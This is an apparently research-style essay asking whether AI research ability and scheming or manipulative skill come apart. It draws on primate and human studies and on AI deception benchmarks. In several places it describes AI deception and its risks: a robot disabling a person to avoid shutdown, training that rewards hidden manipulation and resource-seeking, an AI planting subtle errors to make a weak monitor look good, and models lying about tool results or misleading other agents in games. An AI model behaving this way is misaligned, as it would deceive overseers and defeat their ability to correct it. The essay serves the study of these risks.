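In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues tested whether diet or social life better explained brain size in more than 140 primate species. Fruit eaters had brains about 25 percent larger than leaf eaters of the same body size. Once the researchers accounted for diet, neither group size nor social or mating system helped to predict brain size. Lauren Powell and two colleagues published a similar analysis the same year and also found more support for ecological explanations than for group size, but they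 warned that the results depended on which set of brain measurements they used.

This challenges the idea that social rivalry made primate brains grow, but it is compatible with Byrne and Corp's result. Brains that grew because primates needed to find fruit could still be useful for deceiving rivals. Group size is also a crude measure of social life. A monkey in a small group of ambitious rivals may face harder social problems than one in a large, peaceful group.

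In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a mathematical model of how brains and bodies grow when brain tissue uses a lot of energy but also provides skills for getting more. They varied the mix of problems that individuals faced to find which would produce brains and bodies the size of ours. The best match was 60 percent ecological problems that people face alone, such as finding food, 30 percent problems that they solve by cooperating, and 10 percent competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the part closest to office politics, contributed essentially nothing.

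In the model, rivalry between individuals tends to cause an arms race in which everyone grows a brain that uses a lot of energy, but nobody gets more food. Cooperation can make brains smaller, because individuals can rely on one another's skills. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how individuals use skills to get energy, so the percentages are estimates of what could explain human brain size, not measurements of what happened.

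Some species deceive more than others, and this needs explaining even if rivalry didn't make our brains large. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* proposes that cooperation itself is the cause. Animals that help only those who help them will soon stop helping an obvious cheat, but a cheat that hides its cheating can keep receiving help. Deception becomes less useful as it becomes more common, so honest and deceptive animals can coexist. The model predicts more deception in species that cooperate in more ways, and Byrne and Whiten's records fit that prediction.

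### Strong links between species, weak links between people

Deception is linked to other kinds of intelligence much more clearly across primate species than among people, whose intelligence is only weakly related to their skill at lying. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared about 60 primate species using published reports of tool use, new behaviors, learning from others, extracting hidden food and tactical deception. Species with high rates of one tended to have high rates of the others, and a single factor explained most of the variation.

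These results don't conflict. A lemur and a chimpanzee differ far more than two students do, and that wider range strengthens the correlation across species. The measures also differ, as the species study counts how often animals show a behaviour in the wild, while the lying experiments test how well people lie. A generally curious and active species might show every behaviour often without being especially good at any of them.

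But a species can also gain much more in one kind of ability than in another. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. On the social tests, which included learning from a demonstration and understanding what someone was trying to do, they scored about twice as high as either ape. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that macaques did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tests, despite having much smaller brains. If those tests are accurate, physical and social reasoning don't improve at the same rate as brains get larger, even though the two usually rise together across species.

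## Which parts of the human evidence could carry over to AI?

The evidence so far comes from people and other primates, whose brains evolved. Using it to predict how AI systems will turn out requires extra assumptions, some of which are weaker than the evidence.

### From people to AI, step by step

The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Among people, talent for research and skill at manipulation are only weakly related.
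2. Abilities in AI systems go together in roughly the way human abilities do.
3. An AI system could therefore be excellent at AI research and poor at manipulating people.
4. A system that is poor at manipulating people can't scheme successfully.

If all this is right, developers could hand AI research to such a system without much fear that it would deceive them.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, though several people have defended parts of it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo came close in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Ngo pointed out that evolution did very little to adapt human brains to science. He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one equally good at taking over the world, because taking over the world draws more on what humans evolved to do. But his reasoning relies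 on evolutionary history and doesn't depend on how intelligence and manipulation correlate among people.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does outstanding scientific work and can't deceive anyone, so scientific ability can exist without skill at deception. But developers need to know whether a system that can form hypotheses, write code and judge results would probably be a poor schemer. A weak correlation between intelligence and Machiavellian skill in people doesn't show that it would. Most of the human studies also measured general intelligence instead of research talent.

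Some writers have other reasons to think abilities separate easily in machines. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in a particular domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities elsewhere. Either view allows for an AI that is brilliant at research but can't manipulate anyone. But if AI abilities follow a strange pattern of their own, correlations among humans are a poor guide to it. These views therefore support the conclusion that intelligence and manipulative skill can separate in AI, but undermine the use of human evidence to reach it.

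Pinker's examples are also out of date. He described the AI systems of the 2010s as idiot savants, with little ability to solve problems they weren't built for. A single language model can now write code, draft a condolence letter and play one side of a salary negotiation.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

A capable system might also be safe because it has no wish to scheme. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Humans want status and survival because natural selection favored ancestors who did. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

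LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other animals. Orangutans are among the most intelligent, yet they live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker also distinguishes being smart from wanting something, and adds that a designed system could just as easily be altruistic.

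LeCun and Zador also say that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. CoinGeek quotes LeCun as saying that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. But Einstein is only one example, and Swedish politicians turned out to be more intelligent than the people they represented. The near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism is much better evidence that more intelligent people are no more inclined to manipulate others.

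Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange on Facebook that a system doesn't need any such taste. Suppose a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it gets there, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. With a 5 percent chance of being switched off, the robot succeeds 95 percent of the time if it leaves the button alone and 100 percent of the time if it presses it. A robot that only maximizes its chance of fetching coffee will press the button, even if the chance of being switched off is one in a million. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals make it useful to stay switched on and to acquire power.

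Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. In the example, if pressing the button led to a 10 percent chance that other people stopped the robot, the robot would do better not to press it. But his objection is less reassuring about scheming than about open attack. A robot that expects retaliation has a reason to hide what it is doing, because people don't retaliate against a lie they haven't noticed.

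LeCun also argued that wanting something as a means is a much weaker drive than wanting it by instinct, since otherwise orangutans would seek dominance too. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could correct the goal when problems appeared. Russell answered with the example of Facebook, which had maximized clicks for years before finding that this was the wrong goal and changing it. LeCun considered this an ordinary correction of a mistake, but Russell thought it showed that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong goals.

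Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers will notice a bad goal in time to fix it. LeCun's plan works well if the system's mistakes are visible, as Facebook's eventually were, but much less well if the system behaves properly whenever someone is checking, as a successful schemer would.

The human evidence supports LeCun's claim about drives but doesn't refute Russell's claim about planning. When Sarzyńska and colleagues made lying the best way to succeed, the more intelligent extraverts lied more often. People can recognize when deceit would help them even if they have no special liking for it.

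### How training could reward manipulation

AI systems get their tendencies from training instead of evolution. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for scheming, argues in *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) that training could supply the motive that LeCun and Zador think is missing. Its argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely.

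On a 20-minute coding task, an AI agent gains little by collecting resources. On a research project that lasts months, extra computing power lets it run more experiments, so agents with more of it will tend to produce better results. If an agent gets computing power by misleading a colleague about how promising its project is, and the project then scores well, training reinforces the deception as well as the research. Apollo Research expects this to happen by default, without anyone intending it.

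Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave a similar example in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. A company asks a powerful AI to cure cancer, and the AI keeps finding that money, data, laboratory equipment and computing power help. Training rewards it for getting these resources across many tasks, until it has something like a strong preference for having them. Other people want these resources too, so the AI may then learn that it can get more of them by tricking people.

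Supervisors can penalize manipulation when they see it, but Apollo Research argues that no supervisor sees everything. An agent that misbehaves without getting caught receives the reward for a good result and avoids the penalty, so training favors hidden misbehavior over obvious misbehavior. Cooperation among animals may favor hidden cheating in a similar way.

The argument assumes that manipulation works in the training tasks. An agent that writes code alone in a sealed test environment has no colleagues to mislead, though it can still mislead the program or person that scores its work. The argument also assumes that a habit learned in training carries over to other situations. Apollo Research illustrates this with a mathematical model in which an AI that learns to game one scoring system becomes more likely to try gaming others, but calls it a toy model, not a prediction. Apollo also acknowledges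 that there is no scientific consensus on how likely advanced systems are to scheme.

If the argument is right, motive and skill would grow together much more in AI systems than they seem to in people. A human can be willing to manipulate but remain bad at it, because half-hearted or clumsy attempts mostly go uncorrected. Training that rewarded only successful manipulation would make an AI both more inclined to manipulate and better at it.

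### Social skill as brainwork

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a reason to doubt that a very intelligent AI with a motive to scheme would be clumsy at it, and so perhaps easy to catch. He argues that when people hear the word "intelligence", they think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, and then object that success also takes charisma. But charisma, he points out, comes from the brain too. An AI that became much better at what brains do would presumably become better at charming people as well.

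He also argues that the differences among humans are tiny compared with those between species. A tactless professor may be hopeless at politics by her department's standards, but she is far more skilled than a chimpanzee, since she can write a grant application, flatter a stranger by letter and follow a television drama in which one character has a false belief about what another knows. The wiki entry *general intelligence* uses the phrase for what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and treats *g* as a different concept.

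On this view, correlations among people come from a very small part of the range of ability, like correlations within a single class of nine-year-olds. Successive AI systems could differ more widely, as children of different ages do.

The assumption that different mental abilities improve together is the weak point. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces after a stroke while their reasoning stays intact. The comparison between species also gives mixed support, since the children in Herrmann's experiments did better than chimpanzees on social tests but not on physical ones. A jump in ability can be very uneven, and an AI's could be uneven in the opposite direction, with research ability far ahead of social skill.

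Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer an AI's social ability from the tactlessness of some scientists, but it doesn't let us predict how socially skilled an AI with a given level of research ability will be.

### Using research ability to gain other abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that AI systems could have very lopsided abilities. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that an AI can use some abilities to produce others, so one with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills.

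Human researchers can do little to improve their own social skills with their technical expertise. A chemist who handles people badly can read a book about negotiation, but she can't use chemistry to rebuild her social instincts. AI research is different because it develops methods for producing abilities. A system that can train a model to write better code may also be able to train one to negotiate better, and it could use those methods on a copy of itself.

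Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology, making money, and improving its own intelligence. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization in it. Someone who rejects the idea that any system will reach that standard could still worry about conversion, because an AI that only went from a poor liar to a decent one could be more dangerous to a research laboratory.

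To turn its intelligence into skill at persuasion, an AI system would need not only knowledge but also computing power, permission (or a way to do without it), and some means of practicing on people or realistic imitations of them. If the developers didn't want it to become more persuasive, it would have to hide the project from them while it was still bad at hiding things. A laboratory that checks every large training run would have a fair chance of noticing. Bostrom's argument is more worrying if the developers themselves ask the system to make its successor better with customers, because then the system wouldn't have to hide the work.

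The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, has a broader objection. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution brought no such power. He suggests that a supercomputer may have as little control over us as an elephant has over mice, even though the elephant's brain is far larger. If Davis is right, greater general ability might bring an AI little extra power over people, and a developer would have to look at each ability separately.

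### What differs between people and AI systems

Some of the separation in people comes from how they spend their time. A chemist who works 50 hours a week in the laboratory for 20 years has spent about 50,000 hours there that she couldn't use to learn how to handle a committee. She may also have chosen chemistry partly because committees bored her. An AI system doesn't have to choose a career, because developers can train one model on both technical and social tasks, and every copy starts with what the original learned. This makes uneven skills less likely in an AI than in a person, although developers also have limited budgets and may spend most of them on tasks that sell.

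Human brains are also limited in size, because they have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. If social and scientific skill competed for space, a larger AI model could have more room for both. This also weakens the hopeful argument, but probably not by much, because the positive correlations among mental tests suggest that competition for space isn't a major reason people differ.

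Intelligence and Machiavellian skill may separate further in AI than in humans, because humans inherit social abilities. Even the most tactless scientist has a brain that evolved for life in groups, whether the main pressure was rivalry, as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds, or cooperation. She recognizes anger, feels embarrassment and learned to lie as a small child without being taught. An AI system inherits none of this, so it could in principle do excellent research while being worse at handling people than any healthy adult.

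Human writing gives language models a substitute for that inheritance. Summerfield and colleagues point out that people devise many kinds of schemes to deceive others and gain power, and that these strategies will appear in models' training data. That data is likely to include spy novels, fraud trials and guides to office politics. A model could copy the strategies as it copies other complex planning. An AI trained only on mathematics and code might lack this knowledge, but the leading language models are trained on much more.

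A model that has read about manipulation may still be bad at it. EVR knew how to behave, but his marriage still failed. A language model might likewise explain perfectly how a swindler keeps his story consistent, then contradict itself a few days into its own deception. So training on human text probably gives a model some knowledge of manipulation, but how well the model could carry out a long scheme remains unclear.

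The choice of training tasks is the best reason to expect separation. Developers can check automatically whether a program runs or a proof is valid, which makes code and mathematics convenient for reinforcement learning. Scoring how well a model managed a suspicious supervisor is harder, and few developers would want to do it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a toy model to show how lopsided systems could result. It defines a system's power as the product of three kinds of intelligence, one of them social. If scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all took the same effort to build, the products would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system would be the most powerful. The equal effort is an assumption, chosen to show that specialization can make a system more powerful.

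But developers also reward chatbots for answers that people like, which is a kind of practice at pleasing people. And if Apollo Research is right, long research tasks will reward manipulation even when nobody intends it. A developer who wants an AI researcher that can't scheme would have to keep checking what the tasks actually reward.

Intelligence and scheming skill are less likely to be separate in an AI that does AI research, because this field, unlike others, teaches the AI about itself. Studying catalysts teaches a chemist nothing about the people who run the department, but an AI system that studies AI learns how laboratories train models, what their tests look for, which kinds of misbehavior the monitoring tends to miss, and how developers respond when they find a problem. A schemer would need to know these things. An AI that excelled at chemistry but knew nothing about machine learning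 would therefore be a better candidate for a harmless genius than one that excelled at AI research.

A model can know these facts without using them. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a third-person understanding of how people evaluate language models from a first-person one, in which a model applies that knowledge to its own situation. They compare a model that can identify transcripts of tests to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Apollo Research reports that the gap between knowing and using is narrowing. Its earlier tests had to make information about oversight extremely obvious, whereas recent models routinely reason about the purpose of a task without such help.

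### Reading human characters into machines

Summerfield and colleagues warn that people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that behaves a little like a person. In ape language research, this led scientists to see sentences in what may have been begging for food. The group thinks some researchers now make the same mistake with AI, for example when they call a model "willing" to blackmail someone after it followed an elaborate story that left few other options. Like an actor playing a gangster, a language model can play a character without revealing how it behaves otherwise, and it isn't clear that any of its many characters is the real one.

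Their warning concerns claims that AI systems scheme, but it applies equally to claims that they are too innocent to scheme. The brilliant, socially helpless scientist is also a human character. If a model answers questions about machine learning very well but is stiff and literal in small talk, a user may assume it resembles that character. Stiffness is some evidence of poor social skill in a person, because it is tiring to fake and most people would avoid it if they could. But a model's stiffness may be a style that training happened to produce, and a different instruction might make the same model sound like a charming salesman.

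Summerfield and colleagues also say that nobody knows how capability and propensity are related in AI, or how either grows as models get larger. They recommend testing the two separately. Research ability and skill at deception should also be tested separately, since a human stereotype can't show whether the two go together in a given model.

### The physicist who kept quiet

An AI that was excellent at research but poor at office politics would be safe only if scheming required the same skills as office politics. The case of Klaus Fuchs suggests that it may not.

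Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and the following year he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After the war he ran the theoretical physics division at Harwell, the British atomic research center, and kept passing secrets until 1949. Security officers had reports of his communist past but cleared him for secret work several times.

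He did this without much intrigue. Colleagues knew him as quiet, reserved and hardworking, and some at Los Alamos trusted him to look after their children. He didn't have to talk anyone into giving him the secrets, since he needed them for his job and had produced some of them himself. He met his contacts only occasionally. Most of the time, he deceived his colleagues just by doing good physics and not telling them that he was passing on secrets.

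Fuchs is an imperfect example of a man who was bad at politics, since people liked him and he rose to a senior position. But his espionage didn't depend on being better at politics than the physicists around him. He needed self-control, patience and access, and his scientific talent gave him the access. The lying experiments also suggest that deception doesn't require exceptional skill, since Wright and colleagues' listeners could hardly tell truth from lies. If the people checking do no better, an ordinary liar will usually go undetected.

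Fuchs's weakness showed when he faced a skilled opponent in person. British and American intelligence had identified him from decoded Soviet messages, but the British needed a confession because they didn't want to reveal the messages in court. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, questioned him politely over several weeks, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. A better manipulator might have kept denying it, but by then Fuchs had been giving away secrets for most of a decade.

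One spy's case can show that a scheme like this is possible, but not how often such schemes succeed. Fuchs also had professionals to arrange his meetings, which an AI system would probably lack. Developers can read an AI system's notes to itself and rerun the same situation many times to see if it ever behaves differently, and they are learning to examine its internal workings. Fuchs's colleagues couldn't do any of this with him. An AI may therefore need considerably more skill than Fuchs did to keep a secret.

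Research ability could give an AI some Machiavellian skill. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to find out whether a new monitoring method catches dishonest models. To make a bad method look good, the AI could test it on easy examples or leave a small error in the analysis that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. It wouldn't need charm to do this, but it would need to know which mistakes reviewers overlook, and a strong researcher is likely to know that. Apollo Research describes a similar danger, in which a scheming AI has a plausible justification for each research decision and no single decision looks obviously wrong.

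Poor social skill in an AI would protect a laboratory from some schemes, especially those that require talking a person into something. It would offer much less protection against a scheme that only has to fool a reviewer reading a technical report, since an AI that couldn't win over a hostile committee might still manage that.

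## Do research ability and deceptive ability separate across AI models?

Researchers can study the psychologists' question directly in AI models by giving many models the same technical and social tests and checking whether the same models do well on both. Models with better academic scores also tend to be better at games of deception, at least when the comparison includes both weak and strong models. How often a model deceives is much harder to predict from its ability.

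### Turning many benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, such as exam questions or programming problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that each model has one level of capability, that each benchmark has one level of difficulty, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

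score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

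They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives predicted scores of about 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5.

This method assumes that one number is enough, whereas principal component analysis tests how well a single number does. It computes a weighted sum of each model's benchmark scores, using the weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, the first sum would capture little more than the second.

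In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, as people do on mental tests. The second component was much smaller and hard to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern, with Claude models doing better than their formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

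Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

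This difference matters a great deal for whether an AI could be a brilliant researcher but unable to scheme. If the link between the two abilities is deep, training a better researcher would also produce a better schemer, even if nobody wanted one. If the link is contingent, scheming skill might stay low unless training rewarded it. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either case.

Researchers have also disagreed about how many factors there are. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the first analysis of this kind was by Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three related factors among 29 models: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. A year later, Ruan and colleagues described models' performance with several components, according to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025). A more recent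 analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found a single factor that explained 75 percent of the variation. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so we can't tell from them whether deception belongs to a general factor, even a very strong one.

### Why models aren't like a sample of people

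Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one component accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent for people. Models aren't independent cases, so the higher figure doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people do.

Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. This alone produces high correlations between abilities, just as skill at arithmetic and skill at lying would correlate strongly across a school with pupils from 5 to 18. Correlations may also be higher because models learn from much of the same internet text and developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of .73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher when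 a benchmark covers models from many years.

Krakauer tried to avoid this problem by looking at shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from .90 to .43.

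Newer models may therefore be more specialized, but four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Some benchmarks had also become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, which weakens correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

### Academic skill and social skill

In 2024 Ruoxi Xu and colleagues gave 13 language models a test of social judgment based on real-life situations. They found a fairly low correlation between social judgment and academic ability and concluded that the two were distinct. A written test like this has the same weakness as a situational judgment test for people, because knowing the best response isn't the same as carrying it out.

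In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models instead played against one another in a tournament of 22 games and received chess-style ratings. Six were hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Ratings in these six games correlated at .81 and .76 with two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and at about .9 with two theory-of-mind tests. Ratings in economic games such as bargaining were almost unrelated to the academic tests, but those ratings came from only two competitive games and were less reliable.

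A correlation of .81 is far higher than any that psychologists have found between intelligence and lying. But with only ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .35 to .95. The models also ranged from tiny ones to GPT-5-mini. When the smallest played a villager in Werewolves, it voted for a werewolf only 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random voting. Including models this weak makes a high correlation more likely, and the correlation among leading models could be much lower.

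Even the stronger models were bad at keeping secrets. In the game Chameleon, every player except the Chameleon is told a secret word. Each player gives a clue to show that they know the word, but the clue mustn't reveal it to the Chameleon, who is trying to blend in. GPT-5-mini never used the secret word as its clue, but it named the word in the discussion afterward in 70 percent of its games. GPT-4o did so in 96 percent. In one game the players hinted at rugby with words such as "scrum" and "tackle", and then one of them explained that the clues all pointed to rugby.

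Secret keeping correlated at only .34 to .51 with the academic tests, but at .85 or higher with one of the theory-of-mind tests. This fits the suggestion that research ability and scheming ability are most likely to diverge in modeling a suspicious overseer. But the prompt didn't include a warning that the Chameleon could read what the players wrote in the discussion, and a reminder might have been enough to stop them from revealing the secret.

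### Liars and lie detectors

Wright and colleagues found that people who were good at lying also tended to be good at catching liars. Hidden-role games let researchers check whether the same is true of AI models.

In *Hoodwinked*, an early study from 2023, models played a murder game. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with it more often than killers controlled by smaller models. *WOLF* (2025) reports that lie detection lagged behind deception and describes similar results from several other games. The study *Among Us* compared 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at producing deception than at detecting it.

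He et al. compared ten AI models at Resistance, a game in which some players are spies who secretly sabotage the others. GPT-5-mini was the best at playing against the spies but only average as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was also about average as a spy but the worst at playing against them. Deceiving and detecting deception therefore seem to be partly separate skills in AI models, although the two roles also differ in other ways, such as how many teammates a player has.

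Some models may already hide their roles in the game Mafia better than people do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. A detector was less accurate at identifying the mafia in the AI games. GPT-4o may be a skilled deceiver, or its honest and dishonest players may all write in the same polite style, which would make them hard to tell apart even if the model had no skill at deception.

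Practice can make a model much better at a game of deception. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games of Werewolves against itself and then write a strategy guide. When it read the guide before playing as the werewolves, its win rate against the same model without a guide rose from 37 to 67 percent. The guide didn't change the model, so a gain in general capability can't explain the improvement. Guides written from other games gave no clear benefit, and guides for two other hidden-role games made little difference. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trained a model specifically to play Werewolf, including its deceptive side.

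### Where persuasive power comes from

The best evidence on AI's social skill compares AI with highly skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted about it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

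On a 100-point scale, the debaters raised agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points, but this lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

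If a model persuades people largely by producing many relevant facts quickly, its persuasiveness draws on the same knowledge that makes it useful for research. Limiting the length of an AI's messages would make it less persuasive, though an AI restricted this way still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world. This is not direct evidence about scheming, because the AI openly argued for a position the researchers had assigned.

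In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and others compared models of different sizes and tried extra training aimed at persuasion. The extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and better prompts by as much as 27 percent. Both had a larger effect than increasing model size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Targeted training can therefore make a model much more persuasive without a comparable gain in general capability.

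### Lying under pressure

A model that can deceive may still rarely do so. Newer models do better on tests of deception, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the instructions in these tests usually supply the goal.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured how often models lie under pressure. For each of 1,500 examples, they asked a model neutral questions about a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, to find out what it believed. They also gave it a task that created a reason to say something else. They counted the model as lying if its answer to the task contradicted its belief.

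Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of .87) but also to lie more often (a correlation of -.60 between computing power and honesty). The scoring may explain some of the difference in lying, because a model without a consistent belief about a fact couldn't be counted as lying about it, and less knowledgeable models had fewer such beliefs. Honesty also varied widely among models from different developers. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent. Ren and colleagues think developers' training choices probably explain much of the variation in honesty.

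Those models are now old, but tests of newer ones also find that capability is a poor guide to honesty. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, wrote 1,532 office and coding tasks in two versions each. One version was neutral. The other added a temptation to deceive, such as a reward, a threat of replacement or a weak system of checks. In one kind of task, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the model can either admit this or claim to have downloaded the file. These are some of the deception rates in the tempting versions:

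| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46% | 27% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27% | 11% | 94% |

More capable models tended to deceive less when using tools, but slightly more when coding. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on a separate benchmark of long tasks, yet GLM deceived about twice as often in such tasks. Claude models deceived more often in coding than GPT models of similar coding ability. A Claude model judged the results, but any bias toward Claude models should have made them look less deceptive.

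The two Claude models in the table differ in capability, but their deception rates are nearly identical. Their shared training probably explains the similarity, and it makes them weaker evidence than two independent models would be.

Temptation also changed the rankings. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 percent of the neutral long tasks but in almost all of the tempting ones. But more temptation didn't always lead to more deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four temptations at once instead of one, its deception rate fell from 59 to 19 percent and it refused many more tasks. The combination may have made the invitation to deceive too obvious.

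### The same models in a different test

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four AI agents had to choose among four rooms. Three rooms contained food, which was worth more to an agent that didn't share it, and the fourth was a "death room" where agents lost points. Only one agent knew which room was which. It could warn the others and still get a room to itself by coordinating with them. Nobody asked or pressured the models to deceive.

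GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other agents in 6 percent of its games as the informed agent. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. More capable models from the same developer weren't more honest. Of the three Claude models, the least capable, Claude Sonnet 5, had the lowest rate, at 59 percent.

Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, which makes some of these rates higher than a stricter definition would. But Claude Opus 5 also suggested the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its games. The models may have treated deception as fair play in a competitive game. When all the agents knew that one of them had the information, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models.

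A single deception rate is limited evidence about a model. Terra and Opus 5 deceived about equally often in the tempting long tasks of *DecepEval*, at 85 and 83 percent, but their rates in *Four Bridges* were 6 and 100 percent. Neither study includes newer models such as GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and figures from the developers' own reports would be hard to compare unless both companies had used the same tests.

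Developers can also change a model's propensity to deceive. Casey and colleagues reduced deception in a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to 6 percent with honesty training and to zero by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. Neither result shows that the model lost the ability to deceive.

### Testing research and scheming in the same models

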